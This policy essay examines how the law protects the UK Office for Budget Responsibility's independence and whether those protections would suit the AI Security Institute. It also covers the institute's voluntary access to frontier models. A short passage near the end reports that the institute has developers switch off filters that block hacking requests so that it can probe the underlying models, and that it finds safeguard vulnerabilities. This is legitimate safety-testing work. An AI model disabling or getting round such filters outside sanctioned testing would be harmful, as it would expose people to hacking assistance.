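The OBR must take the government's policies into account, but section 5(3) of the 2011 Act forbids it to consider what any alternative policy would do. Under the Charter, the OBR also should not comment on the merits of government policies. For instance, it can estimate how much a planned tax rise would bring in, but it cannot compare that with a different tax or call the rise a mistake. It can model events that are not policies, such as an ageing population.

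This provision is meant to protect the OBR from pressure by all political parties. Before an election, each party would like an official body to certify its own plans and find faults in its opponents'. The Treasury Committee wanted the OBR to be free to assess parties' plans, as Robert Chote, its first permanent chair, had suggested to the MPs. Ministers replied that civil servants could not examine other parties' policies, and that the OBR would seem less impartial if it judged between rival plans.

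The ban also suits ministers, because it spares them from defending a Budget against an official estimate that another plan would have worked better. At the 2010 seminar, several experts were puzzled that the interim OBR could not comment on the fiscal rules. Fiscal councils in other countries were far more likely to comment on the general conduct of fiscal policy.

### Access to government information

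A department could weaken an awkward forecast by withholding the data behind it. Section 9 therefore gives the OBR a right of access to all the government information it reasonably needs for its main duty. The OBR can also require the people who hold the information to explain it. Budd's team had relied on an agreement with Osborne for access and advised him to strengthen it through legislation.

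The right covers information held by ministers and government departments, but not by companies or anyone else outside central government. It is subject to other laws, including those on data protection and the confidentiality of people's tax affairs. The Act sets no penalty for a department that refuses.

The risk of bad publicity partly takes the place of a penalty for withholding information. Before a Budget, the government estimates what each new measure will cost or raise, and the OBR scrutinises the estimate. Under paragraph 4.10 of the Charter, the OBR must state whether it agrees, disagrees or has had too little time or information to judge. A Chancellor who holds back the details of a popular tax cut therefore risks the OBR officially stating on Budget day that it could not check the figure.

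### Appointment and dismissal

The Chancellor cannot change a forecast but could try to replace the people who make it. Under Schedule 1 of the 2011 Act, the Chancellor appoints the chair and the two other members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, but each appointment needs the Treasury Committee's consent. All three must have relevant knowledge or experience. They serve for five years and can be reappointed once.

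The Chancellor can dismiss them only on listed grounds, and again only if the MPs consent. The grounds include misconduct, bankruptcy and three months' absence from meetings, but not producing an embarrassing forecast. Some are loose, though, such as being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, or breaking the terms of appointment, some of which the Chancellor sets. In a disputed case, the MPs' veto would probably matter more than the wording of the grounds.

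Osborne had proposed this "double lock" for the chair alone, and the government extended it to the other two members at the committee's request. According to the Institute for Government, these are the only appointments the Treasury Committee can veto.

The veto cannot make a Chancellor fill a post. Richard Hughes resigned as chair on 1 December 2025, after outsiders gained early access to the OBR's Budget forecast through a fault on its website. The Treasury opened applications for a successor on 20 February, but the post was still vacant in late June. The two remaining members ran the OBR jointly in the meantime.

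Reappointment is another weak point, because a chair who wants a second term needs the Chancellor's support. In the same Act, Parliament avoided this problem for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the National Audit Office, by setting a single ten-year term. Removing the Comptroller requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The government did not want the OBR to be a parliamentary body of that kind. It argued that the OBR should answer to the Chancellor as well as to Parliament because it produces the government's official forecasts.

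### Non-executive members and outside reviewers

Pressure on an official body can be too mild to cause a resignation, and its leaders may prefer not to complain about a department they work with every week. The OBR therefore has at least two non-executive members, who take no part in forecasting. The OBR nominates them and the Chancellor appoints them. MPs cannot veto the appointments. The non-executives must keep the OBR's work under review, and its annual report must include their assessment of how far it has been free to use its discretion and how far it has acted objectively, transparently and impartially. In the explanatory notes on Schedule 1, Treasury officials described this as a legal basis for the non-executives' role in safeguarding the OBR's independence.

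The Treasury Committee wanted the non-executive members to have a duty to warn MPs of any threat to the OBR's independence. HM Treasury expected them to do so but called it a "moral obligation" and left it out of the law. It also chose not to recruit them as technical experts, in case they became rivals to the chair on the public finances. They are unpaid. There were two until Dame Susan Rice's term ended on 19 June 2026. Baroness Hogg agreed to stay for another year to maintain continuity.

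The non-executives must also appoint an outside expert at least once every five years to review the OBR's reports, and the OBR must publish the review and lay it before Parliament. This guards against errors and habits that the OBR might not notice or admit, and it provides an independent assessment that ministers must contend with if they call the forecasts biased. The government said in November 2010 that the legislation did not need to include a review, but the Act that Parliament passed four months later included this one.

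The Act requires only a review of the OBR's reports, which is narrower than the review the committee had asked for. The MPs also wanted outsiders to examine the OBR's remit and accountability, and to consider whether it should become a parliamentary body. In practice, reviewers have looked beyond the reports. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, carried out the third review in 2025, and one of her 11 recommendations was about the OBR's funding.

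### Money and staff

A finance minister can punish a forecaster for unwelcome forecasts by cutting its budget, and the Act does little to stop this. Under paragraph 17 of Schedule 1, the Treasury may pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The Treasury pays this money as grant in aid from its own estimate.

Most of the protections are outside the Act. In 2010 the government promised that the OBR would have at least one separate line in the Treasury's estimate and could send Parliament its own memorandum alongside it. If the Treasury cut the OBR's budget, MPs would see the cut and could read the OBR's account of it. The government also promised the OBR a multi-year budget, so that a Chancellor could not easily respond to one bad forecast by cutting its funding the next year.

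Van Geest recommended going further by giving the OBR a budget that always extends at least three years ahead and that it can spend as it sees fit. The Treasury wrote both points into the February 2026 Charter. The OBR has £6.372 million a year from 2025-26 to 2027-28, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). When it published that report in June 2026, the settlement had less than two years left, so the Treasury still had to extend it to meet the Charter's three-year commitment. The sum is also fixed in cash, so with inflation at 2 per cent it would buy about 4 per cent less in the third year than in the first.

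The OBR spent £5.99 million in 2025-26, more than four-fifths of it on staff. It had 55 employees at the end of March 2026, up from 49 a year earlier and well above the 20 or so the government expected in 2010. Its budget is about a tenth of AISI's original settlement of £60 million a year.

The National Audit Office again has stronger protection. It prepares its own budget estimate, which a commission of MPs reviews and puts to the House of Commons. The MPs must consider any Treasury advice, but they make the decision.

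### The contact log

A minister might still phone the chair and informally press for a less gloomy forecast. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers, their political advisers (special advisers) and the officials in their private offices. This gives ministers a reason not to make improper calls. If a forecast later looks suspicious, journalists and MPs can check who spoke to whom while the OBR was preparing it.

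The log covers a small part of the OBR's dealings with government. Most of the OBR's contact is with analysts in departments, under the memorandum of understanding. Walsh describes the log as "very transparent" but also cites it as evidence of how closely the OBR and the Treasury coordinate.

### What the OBR still takes from government

The OBR has moved out of the Treasury building and hires its own staff, but it still works largely as Budd's team recommended. Its small core relies on a much larger group of officials elsewhere, including analysts in the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, for information and analysis. The government makes the first estimate of what each Budget measure will cost. The OBR and the Treasury jointly own and develop the main computer model of the economy. Walsh writes that each could keep its own version if they disagreed about it, but as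 of 2021 that did not appear to have happened.

The OBR also buys its personnel, payroll, procurement, finance and IT services from the Treasury, because it is too small to run them cheaply itself. Since the website failure, it has published its main forecasts on GOV.UK, the government's website, although its first leaders thought a separate site was important for showing its independence.

In Walsh's view, these ties make the OBR "much less independent of the Treasury than most people believe". She notes that reviewers from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were more favourable. They pointed out that the OBR directs its own staff, lets outsiders inspect its methods and assumptions, and has strict procedures for other departments' contributions. These judgements are compatible, because Walsh shows that the OBR could not produce its forecasts without the Treasury but does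 not identify a forecast that the Treasury changed. In its latest annual report, the OBR states that ministers, advisers and officials put no pressure on it to change its analysis or conclusions.

That assurance covers pressure on the OBR itself. A minister could instead put pressure on the departmental officials who supply its figures, since they work for ministers. The Treasury Committee saw this risk in 2010 and proposed that the OBR should contribute to the officials' annual appraisals and control their forecasting work in the run-up to a Budget, and that the officials should have a duty to report concerns to it. HM Treasury promised procedures to keep the information objective and said it would explore the appraisal proposal. It rejected giving the OBR control because the officials had other work to do for their departments, and reporting to both would have been complicated. The OBR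 can question the figures it receives and ask officials to explain them.

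## What the OBR's record shows

Supporters of the OBR say that its legal independence took political optimism out of the official forecasts and made investors more willing to lend to the government. Sixteen years of forecasts provide a fair test of the first claim. The second is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what Britain would have paid to borrow without an OBR.

### Forecasts before and after 2010

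A forecaster can make large errors without being biased. One who overestimates growth by 2 points one year and underestimates it by 2 points the next is off by 2 points on average but has no bias. Political interference would show up mainly as bias, because a Chancellor who pressures forecasters nearly always wants a more optimistic forecast.

In a 2023 working paper, the OBR compared 27 of its forecasts with what had happened since, and compared its record with the Treasury's before 2010. It found that its average error was now larger than the Treasury's at every forecast horizon, which it attributed to the "huge and unforecastable hit" from the pandemic.

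Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR at the time, later gave MPs a more favourable summary. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 25 February, he said the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury over the first three years of its forecasts, and further out in years four and five. He presumably made some allowance for the pandemic, since he also said the record looks worse without one. In a 2024 parliamentary answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the Treasury drew on the same working paper and said the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing had "typically been more accurate" than its own.

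Neither summary isolates the effect of independence, because the Treasury and the OBR were forecasting under different economic conditions. Hughes, who worked at the Treasury in the 2000s, remembered growth staying between 2.5 and 2.75 per cent until 2007. The OBR has had to forecast through a pandemic and an energy crisis. Its *Forecast evaluation report 2026* (2026) still attributed a large part of the OBR's errors for 2024-25 to unexpected shocks, particularly the 2022 energy shock.

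A better comparison is with other forecasters who faced the same shocks. An OBR evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that the OBR's forecasts underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it at longer horizons. Other British forecasters made similar errors. Economists at banks have no reason to make the Budget look better, so this is fairly good evidence that the OBR's errors were honest. It is also evidence that independence did not make the OBR better than other forecasters at predicting growth.

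Sir Robert Chote, the OBR's first permanent chair, did not expect it to improve growth forecasts. He told the Treasury Committee that everyone forecasts growth from much the same public information. In his view, the problem before 2010 was less visible judgements about tax and spending, especially forecasts of corporation tax from financial firms, which were persistently too high. Outsiders found it harder to check these judgements against a rival forecast. If the OBR has reduced political bias, the improvement should be largest in these judgements, and comparisons of GDP forecasts would mostly not show it.

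The OBR's own most persistent mistake was about productivity. In 2010 it expected productivity growth to return to about 2.2 per cent a year. By November 2025 it had cut that assumption five times, to 1 per cent. Higher productivity means higher tax revenue, so the OBR gave successive Chancellors more favourable forecasts than events justified, without being asked to. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick who has written a book about the OBR, blamed a habit of the economics profession. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 17 March, he said economists tend to treat the past as a guide to the future, while political economists and economic geographers had stopped expecting the old growth rates to return. A law against ministerial interference does not prevent forecasting errors that come from this habit.

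Errors in forecasting government borrowing have a different cause. Hughes said that in recent years departmental spending accounted for all of the borrowing error in years four and five of the forecast. The OBR had to assume that ministers would keep to their spending plans, and ministers later spent more. Chote gave the example of fuel duty, which governments always plan to raise with inflation but never do. He called the resulting underestimate of borrowing "a feature and not a bug", because Parliament had asked for a forecast of current policy. Hughes was less content with this and welcomed the OBR's newer right to replace implausible departmental plans with its own estimate.

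### The estimate of borrowing costs

The largest figure in this debate comes from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) estimate the saving to Britain at £37 billion to £55 billion a year. They used three academic studies covering many countries, which imply that governments with effective fiscal rules and an independent body to monitor them borrow at interest rates 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower. They multiplied those reductions by Britain's gross government debt, which was about £3.1 trillion according to their figures.

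The summary of their paper credits the saving to independent fiscal bodies, but the estimate is for the combined effect of effective fiscal rules and a monitor. Britain had fiscal rules for 13 years before it had an OBR. The OBR can therefore account for only part of any saving, and the calculation doesn't show how much.

Cause is also difficult to establish, because governments that adopt fiscal rules, keep to them and invite an independent body to check may be the ones that investors already trusted. Researchers can adjust for differences such as debt and growth, but a reputation for prudence is hard to measure. Britain is also a doubtful example of a country with effective rules. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that over the past decade the average British fiscal rule had lasted 1.8 years, and that none had survived long enough for anyone to check it against actual results.

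Finally, Curtice and colleagues apply the lower rate to all the debt at once. The government replaces its debt gradually as old bonds mature, so the lower rate would take years to produce the full saving.

The figure is best read as a rough upper estimate for the whole package. The financial case for the OBR is still strong. If the OBR accounted for only 1 per cent of the lower figure, it would save £370 million a year, nearly 60 times its budget.

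### Ministers leaning on the forecasters

Averages show little about what happens when a minister wants a different answer. The interim OBR came under suspicion within weeks. City A.M.'s *MPs warn over Osborne watchdog* reported that its autonomy was questioned in June 2010, after Sir Alan Budd rushed out employment forecasts. He released them shortly before Prime Minister's Questions, where they were useful to the government.

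The Act did not stop ministers from trying to influence the OBR. In 2014 Danny Alexander, then the second most senior minister in the Treasury, sought changes to a draft of the OBR's main report. Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs over call to change Office for Budget Responsibility's independent forecasts* explains that ministers may ask the OBR to correct facts, but Alexander went further. MPs examined the emails about his requests and published their findings in February 2016. In the Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016), the committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, said the requests gave "the appearance of a Minister trying to lean on the OBR", but seemed to have done little or no damage. The safeguards worked, but slowly, and by the time MPs reported, the forecast was more than a year old and Alexander had lost his seat.

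More recently, ministers have relied on argument. In 2022 the OBR began to explain more openly how it judged whether a policy would make the economy grow, and Hughes said departments then overwhelmed it with proposals. Yuan Yang, a Labour member of the committee, cited Jeremy Hunt's former chief of staff, who described taking the Chief Medical Officer to a meeting with the OBR about back and joint problems. Chote noticed that the evidence always favoured the government's policies. He could not remember the Treasury ever bringing him a paper in ten years that said an earlier policy was working less well than hoped.

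In response, the OBR now adjusts its growth forecast only for policies that would change GDP by at least 0.1 per cent after five years. Six of the 19 policies it had previously counted met this threshold. David Miles, one of the two members who ran the OBR after Hughes left, thought most of what departments sent was useful evidence rather than lobbying. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 19 May, he added that if ministers were never frustrated by the OBR's judgements, those judgements would probably be biased.

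People who deal with the OBR seem to agree that it resists this pressure. Laura van Geest told the same hearing that people had said privately during her 2025 review that they found it independent and impartial. This is modest evidence because they are close to the process, but their private opinions count for more here than public praise would.

Hughes said that he had sometimes relied on the Act in office, especially to get information, and he thought that Chote had done the same. This is the most direct evidence that legal status matters, apart from good habits or appointments. A forecaster with only a minister's promise of access would have had no legal right to cite if the minister changed his mind.

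### The tax cuts of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026-27. The OBR had prepared a draft forecast for his arrival and offered to update it in time for the announcement, but he did not accept.

The Act did not require a forecast alongside Kwarteng's announcement. It required only two forecasts each financial year and let the Chancellor choose the dates. The last forecast, in March, had fallen in the previous financial year, so Kwarteng could wait and still fit both in by the end of March 2023. He also called his announcement a growth plan rather than a formal Budget, which would normally have come with a forecast.

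Investors reacted badly, and on the following Monday the pound fell to a record low of about $1.03. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within days. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to these bonds, and as prices fell they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and Liz Truss announced her resignation as Prime Minister six days later.

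Curtice and colleagues regard the episode as strong evidence that independent forecasts make a government more credible. It does suggest this, but the missing forecast was one of several things that might have alarmed investors. The tax cuts were large, and the government had not said how it would pay for them. It had also just promised to hold down energy bills, at an estimated cost of £60 billion for the first six months. Ministers had dismissed the Treasury's most senior official two weeks earlier, interest rates were rising around the world, and the Bank had confirmed the day before that it would start selling bonds. The pension funds' forced sales then made the fall much worse.

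Hunt, who replaced Kwarteng, cancelled almost all the tax cuts on 17 October, and borrowing costs fell that day, a month before the OBR published its forecast on 17 November. Investors therefore seem to have cared more about the policy than about the missing forecast, although Hunt had already committed to publishing one when he cancelled the cuts.

Hughes made the fairly limited claim to the Treasury Committee that the uncertainty was greater and lasted longer without a forecast. A draft showing debt rising year after year might also have persuaded Kwarteng, before his speech, to announce less. But if he had gone ahead anyway, an official document confirming investors' fears could have made the first day worse.

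Under the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, the government must ask the OBR for a forecast before it announces tax or spending measures worth at least 1 per cent of GDP, a threshold set in the Charter. If ministers announce such measures without asking, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce a report as soon as it can. The Act exempts temporary measures that respond to an emergency, so a government could still act in a pandemic without first asking for a forecast. Hughes was confident that Kwarteng's tax cuts would have triggered the new duty.

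No government had tested the Act by May 2026, according to Tom Josephs, one of the two members who ran the OBR after Hughes left. Chote supported the Act's aim but warned that a forecast takes about eight weeks and depends on officials in several departments, who have other work to do. If a Chancellor ignored the law, the OBR's report would probably arrive long after markets had reacted. The Act is likely to influence mainly Chancellors who don't want to be seen breaking it.

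### The early release of November 2025

In the weeks before the November 2025 Budget, newspapers published many anonymously sourced stories about the OBR's forecast. Some suggested that the forecast had improved at the last minute, or that the OBR had helped the Treasury by choosing a convenient period over which to measure interest rates. Hughes said neither was true. He wrote to the Treasury Committee explaining how the forecast had developed, and noted that the OBR had chosen the period in the summer, before anyone could know whether it would help.

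He could not send the letter on the day he had planned. On the morning of 26 November, people outside government found the OBR's report on its website before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her speech. The OBR had set up its online publishing wrongly. Its forecasts can move markets, so anyone who found the report early could have traded on it.

Hughes resigned five days later and took full personal responsibility. The OBR commissioned two investigations, one led by its non-executive members and the other by the National Cyber Security Centre, and published the results of both. In a conventional government department, a minister would have answered for the mistake in Parliament, but at the OBR the chair had to do it. The OBR's independence protected its forecast from ministers, but the Act's limits on dismissing the chair did not keep him in office after a serious error.

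It is less clear whether the resignation made the OBR better run. Britain lost an experienced chair over a website fault that had nothing to do with Hughes's economic judgement. Curtice and colleagues argue that the OBR's small resources and broad remit were part of the background. They suggest a chief executive or chief operating officer to run the organisation, so that the three economists can concentrate on forecasts. But both former chairs told MPs that the OBR had enough money for its work.

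The repairs also changed how the OBR works with the Treasury, bringing them closer in some ways and separating them in others. The Treasury now publishes the most sensitive documents on the OBR's behalf, and the OBR agreed not to publish its full timetable before the spring 2026 forecast, because each date had set off speculation. For its October forecast, though, the OBR stopped sharing interim rounds with the Treasury as it completed them, which gives ministers fewer drafts to dispute or leak.

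Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026) reported on 23 June that Reeves had nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, to replace Hughes as OBR chair. MPs gave their consent in July. In *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had taken more than six months to put forward a name and then wanted a quick decision, and warned that a future committee might refuse to hurry. Haskel now chairs the OBR and, according to the OBR's *Headline news* (2026), presented its latest forecast on 28 October.

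### What the critics told MPs

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December 2025, 11 days after Hughes resigned. Critics had complained about the OBR's forecasts and power well before then, and the inquiry's four hearings gave them a chance to make their case.

The most serious complaint was that an unelected body now decides what a Chancellor can do. John Glen, a Conservative member of the committee who had been a Treasury minister under Hunt, called the OBR "essentially a sovereign arbiter of short-term outcomes". He said Chancellors are legally free to disagree with it, but after 2022 they know how much doing so would damage them politically. Clift described a less visible effect, in which officials inside the Treasury drop plans because they expect the OBR to give those plans no credit.

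Ruth Curtice, who leads the Resolution Foundation, replied that a Chancellor who disagrees with this referee "can take the penalty anyway". Chote said that 42 of about 55 fiscal watchdogs around the world recommend policies to their governments, which the OBR does not do. Eighteen produce forecasts, and the government must accept them in only two of those cases, neither of them British.

Both former chairs blamed the margins that Chancellors had chosen. If a Chancellor promises to meet a fiscal target and leaves very little room for error, a small change in the forecast can decide whether taxes go up. Miles told the Treasury Committee that a forecast that the government will beat its target by £5 billion might mean a 51 per cent chance of meeting it, and a forecast that it will miss by £5 billion might mean a 49 per cent chance. Ministers and journalists treat the first as a pass and the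 second as a failure. Miles thought it would be excellent if Chancellors more often said they respected the OBR's view but disagreed with it and were going ahead.

Glen is right about the politics and Curtice about the law. The forecast constrains the government because of the fiscal rule, which the Chancellor writes, and the reputation that the OBR was created to earn. A forecaster needs some influence to be useful, even if that influence could threaten democracy.

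In *headroom on the headroom*, the economics writer Dan Davies (2026) argues that small margins are only part of the problem. He says the margin against any rule tied to a forecast five years away will swing at random, producing a "war chest" at one forecast and a "black hole" at the next. Governments find it hard to cut running costs quickly, so they cut investment, which suffers from being stopped and started. Davies also argues that fiscal outcomes have been much worse since 2010. That comparison has the same weakness as the one between the OBR's forecasts and the Treasury's, because the pandemic and the energy crisis fell in the later period. His point about random swings is stronger, and a larger margin would reduce the damage they do but not stop them.

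The second complaint was that the OBR was too cautious. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, said it gave too little credit to reforms that might help the economy grow. Lydia Prieg of the left-wing New Economics Foundation said much the same about spending that prevents later costs, such as those of ill health. She thought producing the official forecast made the OBR wait for very strong evidence before changing its view.

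Curtice replied that the OBR's forecasts had on average been too optimistic, so critics who wanted more generous assumptions had misread the problem. This is a good reply to the claim that the OBR is too pessimistic, but it does not fully answer the complaint, because a forecaster can be too optimistic about the economy as a whole and still undervalue a particular railway or childcare scheme. Clift suggested correcting the general optimism first and then reassessing individual policies.

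The OBR does give some policies credit. When the government increased public investment in 2024, the OBR assumed that each extra £1 would bring in 30p of private investment. Hughes said the research allowed for much higher and much lower figures, so the OBR also modelled a gain of £2 and a loss of 50p. Prieg objected that choosing a figure from the middle of the research range is itself a value judgement that favours existing policy.

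The critics' third criticism concerned the small group of people who make these judgements. Three economists lead the OBR, and Clift said that one of them often settles the main economic assumptions. He added that its leaders since the beginning have had similar training and have all been white men. Curtice wanted five members, noting that comparable committees abroad average six. Miles said that the OBR's staff argue freely with its leaders and that it consults a wide range of outsiders. He feared that if a larger committee published its disagreements, politicians would quote whichever member suited them.

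Prieg and Jessop, who agree on little else, both wanted the Treasury to take back the forecast and an independent body to check it. Under Prieg's plan, a committee of perhaps nine people would publish their separate opinions, and a Chancellor with some expert support could go ahead. Jessop's independent body would step in only if the Treasury made a clear error. Most countries have something closer to this arrangement, which would make it harder to blame the watchdog for an unpopular Budget.

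The main disadvantage of only commenting on a government's forecast is that the watchdog may not get the figures it needs. Josephs said this is the chief complaint of his foreign counterparts who work this way. The OBR gets the figures because the government needs its forecast to write a Budget. Clift, who is critical on other points, agreed.

Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, asked about a "mad, bad or dangerous" government slashing the OBR's budget, which neither camp had discussed much. Hughes confirmed that MPs could only draw attention to the cut. Van Geest thought a budget cut was a greater risk than dismissal, because everyone notices when a minister fires the chair, while a body short of money slowly does worse work and loses its reputation. So far the Treasury has given the OBR more money whenever it has given it more to do, so nobody knows how well the informal protections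 would work against a cut.

In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), published on 23 September, the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and said that calls for reform often came from people who wanted to spend more. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would show the benefits of slow-acting policies but would not be used to judge whether the government meets its fiscal rules. It also asked the government to find time for Parliament to debate the OBR's report on long-term risks. Hillier wanted the new Chancellor to defend the OBR's independence "clearly and regularly". The inquiry's web page, the Treasury Committee's *The OBR*, listed no government response at the start of October, and none appears to have followed since.

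## Which parts of the design suit AI testing

The OBR's designers wanted to protect its forecasters from a Chancellor who wants a more favourable forecast and controls the information, jobs and money they need. Ministers have much the same control over AISI, so most of the OBR's protections would suit it with modest changes. But AISI also depends on private companies, most of them American, for access to their models, and the 2011 Act gives the OBR no rights over companies.

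| OBR protection | Would it suit AISI? | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion over methods and findings | Yes | Outside safety rules for tests that could harm people |
| Committee's veto over appointments and dismissals | Yes | Rules on financial and career ties to developers |
| Non-executives' annual assessment | Yes | Security clearance, and a duty to report pressure from developers |
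| External review every five years | Yes | Much more frequent reviews |
| Multi-year budget with its own line in the estimate | Yes | Room for rising testing costs |
| Log of contacts with ministers' offices | Yes | A matching log for developers |
| Bar on examining alternative policies | Partly | Freedom to recommend fixes to developers |
| Duty to publish every report | Partly | Exceptions that ministers do not control |
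| Duty to report at set times | Partly | A trigger to replace the Budget |
| Right to information | Only within government | A separate power over companies, which may not work abroad |

### Protections that mostly carry over

Parliament could give AISI the OBR's "complete discretion" in almost the same words. AISI would then decide which models to test, how to test them and what to conclude. A minister who wanted to give an instruction like Kyle's in 2025, to test models of any origin, would have to publish it as guidance, which could not cover AISI's methods.

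The OBR's duty to act transparently would need more care if applied to AISI. The OBR can let outsiders inspect its model of the economy without making the model less useful. But if AISI published its exact test questions, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, and the scores would mean much less. AISI can still let outsiders check how Inspect, its free testing software, works without showing them the questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect.

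The double lock on appointments would also work, although somebody would have to choose the committee. The Treasury Committee is the obvious choice for the OBR, but there are at least two candidates for AISI, because the business and science committees both take an interest in AI safety. In September 2026 the business committee's chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

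That month, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, raised a problem that the OBR's appointment rules barely address. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). This happened even though ARIA has its own Act of Parliament.

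The same conflict would be worse at AISI, because AISI judges Anthropic's models, whereas ARIA only funds research. A ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the best candidates, and would have ruled out some of AISI's current senior staff. It would be more practical to require AISI's leaders to sell their shares in AI companies and to wait for a period after leaving before joining one.

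Non-executive members would probably be more useful at AISI than they are at the OBR, since the public can see less of what AISI does. With security clearance, they could read unpublished results and report each year on whether anyone had pressured the testers. External review would also suit AISI, but it would need to happen more often than at the OBR. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had found that the length of hacking task frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued for five years, the tasks would become about 4,000 times longer. A reviewer who came only once in that time would mostly assess methods that AISI had already abandoned.

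The OBR's rolling three-year budget would suit AISI, but a fixed sum might not. A test in which a model works for several days uses far more computing time than one in which it answers a list of questions, so AISI's costs could rise quickly even if it tested the same number of models.

The OBR's bar on examining alternative policies makes little sense if applied literally to AISI, which examines models, though its purpose still applies. AISI would attract less political hostility if it estimated a danger and left ministers to decide whether to legislate. But the Act would have to let it tell developers how to repair a safeguard, since that advice is one of the main benefits of testing a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such testing.

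### How AISI gets to see a model

The OBR's right to information would be worth copying for AISI's dealings with government departments, with exceptions for secret intelligence. It would not give AISI access to a model that exists only on a company's computers.

AISI gets such models by agreement. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan said AISI tested models in "voluntary collaboration" with leading developers and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. AISI tells job applicants they will have "priority access to top models", and it has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend but usually isn't legally binding.

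AISI's access can go beyond early use of the finished product. Developers normally add filters that block requests for help with hacking. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can have these switched off because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. With the filters on, its testers would learn how well the filters work but much less about what the underlying model can do.

Companies have good reasons to agree to testing. They get free testing from specialists, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in AISI's founding paper that only governments can run certain national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. But a developer can stop cooperating without breaking the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or that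 anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

The arrangement came under strain in 2026, mostly because of decisions in Washington. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had used Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The same month, the US government imposed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew both models, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN. The order was temporary. The White House then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI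 to limit next model release* (2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The company had offered the model only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

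Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and justified controlling the models "because they're American companies". Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after several models were launched. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) listed them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

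The official also said this had been American policy for every new frontier model. But the policy cannot have applied to all of them in the same way, because the Cabinet Office said in September that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

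American officials also test models under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But those companies have a strong reason to keep the US government content, because it can order them not to export a model. Britain has no comparable power over them.

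### Whether a British Act could bind an American developer

Parliament can make laws about what foreign companies do abroad, but courts presume that it has not done so unless an Act makes this clear. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its general power to demand documents held abroad by KBR, an American engineering company with no fixed place of business in Britain, because Parliament had not clearly extended the power that far. An Act for AISI would therefore have to state that its right of access covers models held overseas.

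Enforcing it would be harder than writing it. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a demand for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer has more to lose than 4chan because it has British staff and customers and wants a good reputation with governments. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

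The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside "the UK's jurisdictional reach". The companies' headquarters are outside it, but Parliament could still make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer that refused could then lose its British customers.

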